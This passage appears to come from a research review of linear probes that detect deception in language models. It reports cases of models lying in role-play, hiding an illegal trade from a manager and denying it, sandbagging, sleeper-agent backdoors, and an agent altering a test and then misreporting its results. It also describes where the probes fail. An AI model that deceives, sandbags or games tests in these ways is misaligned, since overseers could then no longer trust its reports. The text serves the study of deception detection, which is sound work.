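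They fitted the probe with logistic regression, which looks for the weights that best separate the two groups, instead of subtracting one group's average from the other's. To score a new response, they averaged the probe's scores across all its tokens. They then tested the probe on four sets of Llama's own responses.

| Test | Why the model might deceive | What counted as deception | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
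| Role-play | Its character has a reason to lie | Lying in character | 96.4% |
| Insider trading, report | It has made an illegal trade | Leaving the illegal tip out of a report to its manager | 99.9% |
| Insider trading, follow-up | The manager asks about the tip | Denying that it knew | 97.4% |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | The system prompt orders wrong answers on dangerous topics | Giving an answer that its own reasoning had rejected | 98.3% |

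The insider-trading scenario is the closest of these tests to unintended deception because nobody told Llama to lie. The model plays an automated trader under pressure to make profits. It receives an illegal tip, which it trades on in about a quarter of runs, and the team kept only those runs. The follow-up score is less reliable than the others because the set had only 24 honest responses, compared with 630 deceptive ones.

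The probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses when the threshold was set so that 1% of responses to ordinary requests raised a false alarm. Two layers deeper in the network, the detection rate fell almost to zero on both insider-trading sets, although the probe could still separate deceptive from honest responses there. Many honest responses in these scenarios also crossed the alarm threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that the probe partly detects whether a situation involves deception, regardless of what the model then does.

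The deception was usually obvious from the full transcript, so these scores are little evidence of how well probes detect outputs that fool careful readers, as Wen and colleagues' did. The team also tried a scenario in which an auditor questions an AI agent, but they could not tell whether Llama's false answers were deceptive or just confused. The same uncertainty applies to the wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' probe test.

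### Deception without an instruction

A probe trained on instructions to be dishonest may only detect such instructions. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*. They studied models that respond to dangerous requests with answers that look harmful but contain deliberate errors. They trained their probes on 306 pairs of the same kind the Llama team used.

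To know for certain when an answer was wrong, they used school maths problems in two versions, one about harmless topics and one about crimes such as smuggling. They kept only the problems that a model solved in the harmless version, then gave it the criminal version and instructed it in the system prompt to prevent harm by answering dishonestly. They counted a wrong answer as deception and a right one as honesty. Keeping only problems the model had already solved in other words removes much of the doubt about whether it knew the right answer.

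The probe reached an AUROC of about 96% on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and 94% on Qwen3-32B. The scores are somewhat inflated because the team used the same problems to choose the best layer and to score the probe.

The probes did much worse on small models, with an AUROC of about 63% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 59% for a 7-billion-parameter model called Nemotron. These scores may be low because there was little deception to detect. The small Qwen3 gave only four wrong answers and Nemotron only eleven, and some of these could have been ordinary mistakes. The scores are therefore weak evidence that model size explains Wen and colleagues' result, even though their models were about as small.

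The team also tested whether the probe's direction affects QwQ's behaviour. Without any intervention, the model gave wrong answers to half of the criminal problems. Adding the direction to its activations raised the share to 96%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 5%. The direction therefore influences the model's answers, which a high AUROC alone could not establish.

To get deception without the instruction, Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B on about 900 correct solutions to ordinary problems and 100 wrong solutions to criminal ones. They generated the wrong solutions with the dishonest system prompt, then left that prompt out of the training examples. Where the written reasoning referred to the prompt, they had Claude rewrite the passage so that the model seemed to have decided to deceive on its own.

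The probe worked better on the fine-tuned QwQ than on the fine-tuned Qwen3. QwQ often treated a criminal problem as ordinary arithmetic and solved it correctly. When QwQ decided to deceive, the probe's score rose, and the AUROC appears to have been about 97%. Qwen3 sometimes planned a false answer in its reasoning and then gave the right one. The probe still flagged these responses and could not separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

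The team attributes this failure to unfaithful reasoning (written reasoning that does not match the answer). A simpler description is that the probe detected the plan to deceive. The team averaged the probe's score over both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning often included an explicit plan to fake the solution. Someone reading that text could have flagged the same responses. In the earlier test with the system prompt, GPT-5 read QwQ's reasoning and classified every answer as the probe did.

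This limits what we can infer about Wen and colleagues' models from the success with QwQ. On the reading task, those models chose an answer first and justified it afterwards, so they wrote no plan that a probe of this kind could detect.

### The instruction or the lie

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, May 2026) found a similar gap between preparing a lie and telling it. Its main dataset pairs factual questions with system prompts that call for either honest or false answers. Kumar trained probes on the activations at the last token of each response, for four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. All four probes scored at least 99.8%. The probe on the smallest model scored 99.9%, so even a small model's activations can clearly separate honest from false answers when the prompts call for one or the other.

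In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, however, the model gave the correct answer. This made little difference to the probe, which for the largest model scored 100.0% when the model gave a false answer as instructed and 99.8% when the answer was true. Kumar concludes that the probe detects whether the model has been given a deceptive prompt, not whether it deceives anyone. The probe would produce the same scores if it detected an intention to deceive, so these data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

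A probe like this could still warn a developer that a model is following deceptive instructions, but the models Wen and colleagues trained received no such instructions. Kumar writes that all existing benchmarks for deception probes use system prompts to create their contrast. The fine-tuned QwQ and Qwen3 are exceptions, but they were trained on answers originally elicited with a system prompt.

The probes also transferred badly between kinds of instructed deception. For the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the factual questions scored 46.0% on role-play. It scored 14.7% on a third dataset, in which the model contradicts what it appears to believe, so it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. The same transfer gave 75.3% for the 12-billion-parameter model, whose probe usually ranked the answers correctly.

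Kumar takes these results as evidence against a single direction for deception in general. The paper's other argument for that conclusion is weaker because it relies on the first principal component alone, which scored between 61% and 80% on the factual questions. A logistic regression probe, which is also a single direction, scored above 99% on the same questions. The low scores show only that the activations vary most along a direction other than the probe's.

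The probes also did worse when Kumar asked the models to respond in eight styles, such as poetic, sarcastic or formal academic. The average AUROC for the largest model fell to 48.5%. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the score on the other four to 98.3%, so Kumar attributes the drop entirely to narrow training data.

Kumar also changed the layer for the second experiment, from 27 to 34, and most of the recovery came with that change. At layer 27, a probe trained without the added styles averaged 48.5% on the four unseen styles, the same as its average on all eight. At layer 34, a probe trained without them scored 92.1% on the same four, and the varied training added about six points. A developer who chooses a layer using only clean examples may not discover it is the wrong one until the style changes.

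### Doubts about the labels

All these scores depend on someone deciding which responses are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need of strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also co-wrote the Llama probe study.

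A scale adapted from research on animals distinguishes kinds of deception. A stick insect fools predators by its shape alone. A dog that doesn't need to go out may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, with no idea of what its owner will believe. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think, and would play differently against someone who thought differently. Only the bluff is strategic deception. To tell whether a behaviour is more like the dog's or the poker player's, a researcher can change what the audience seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes too.

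By this standard, a sleeper agent may have only a trained reflex. Role-play is also ambiguous. One test casts the model as a guard who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. The insider-trading test raises the same doubt because the model plays a trading bot with an elaborate persona. In another test, a user said that a correct answer would help build a weapon. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong answer and then announced that it had done so on purpose, which makes it doubtful that this was deception.

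Replacing artificial examples with deception that arises in training would not settle the matter. Smith and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can reward a model for seeming convincing to an automatic judge, which is close to what Wen and colleagues report. But they think such behaviour is probably also a reflex, and they expect reflexes of this kind to depend on separate mechanisms inside the model, with no common mechanism for a probe to detect.

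If Smith and colleagues are right, there was little reason to expect a method that worked on sleeper agents to work on models trained with RLHF, whatever the developers intended. Both results would also be weak evidence about strategic deception, since a detector could catch all reflexive deception and miss all strategic deception, or the reverse. This is still only an expectation. Smith and colleagues allow that detectors trained on simple deception may generalise, and object only that nobody can currently test this.

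### Are model organisms good test cases?

Wen and colleagues conclude from their probe's failure that researchers should test detectors on unintended deception. In the December 2024 AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, who led the work on sleeper agents, argued for studying deliberately planted flaws.

Hubinger compares models with planted flaws to mice in medical research. Scientists give a mouse a disease so that they have something concrete to test treatments on, even though they know many of the results will not carry over to people. Similarly, a planted flaw lets developers try a safety technique on the problem it is meant to solve, without waiting for that problem to arise by itself. Hubinger says that before such models existed, the discussion of deceptive alignment was largely speculation.

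Hubinger also responds to the charge that sleeper agents only have a reflex. Some of them write out their reasoning before they act, and when his team edited that reasoning, the model's behaviour followed the edited text rather than the year in the prompt. He takes this as evidence that these models misbehave because of their reasoning about how to fool their developers. But he acknowledges that the team cannot run this check on models without written reasoning, and the probe's 99.3% came from one of those models.

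Hubinger is more cautious about probes than about other uses of model organisms. He thinks it matters little that researchers planted a behaviour when the question is whether safety training removes it, but much more when testing tools that examine a model's activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues had already raised this worry. He called the probe result suggestive, but said that it "doesn't actually imply that this would work in practice". Wen and colleagues agree with him on this point. He wanted his team's next models to become deceptive with less prompting from researchers.

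Model organisms also vary in how artificial they are, which makes the choice less stark. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that sleeper agents may be too simple, and describe the models trained with RLHF as a more realistic model organism. Wen and colleagues introduced only a flawed reward, whereas the sleeper agents learned from examples of the bad behaviour.

Natural cases can be hard to use even under a broader definition of deception. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines deception by its effects, without requiring intention, and lists badly specified rewards among its causes. But its formal definition still requires the listener to end up with a belief that differs from the model's own, so anyone labelling a wrong program would have to find out whether the model believed the program was right.

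Planted flaws have an advantage because the researcher knows in advance when the bad behaviour should appear. Wen and colleagues cannot tell which errors their model could have recognised, but they could narrow down the candidates with a filter like the one in the maths experiment. The filter would keep only problems that a model solved before RLHF and got wrong afterwards. This would not prove deception, since training can also damage a skill, but it would remove many problems that were too hard for the model.

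Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that act as well as talk, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements. If a coding agent alters a test and then reports that its program passes the original, the researcher has a record of both the alteration and the report. The researcher would still have to rule out confusion, but would have more evidence than a wrong answer alone provides.
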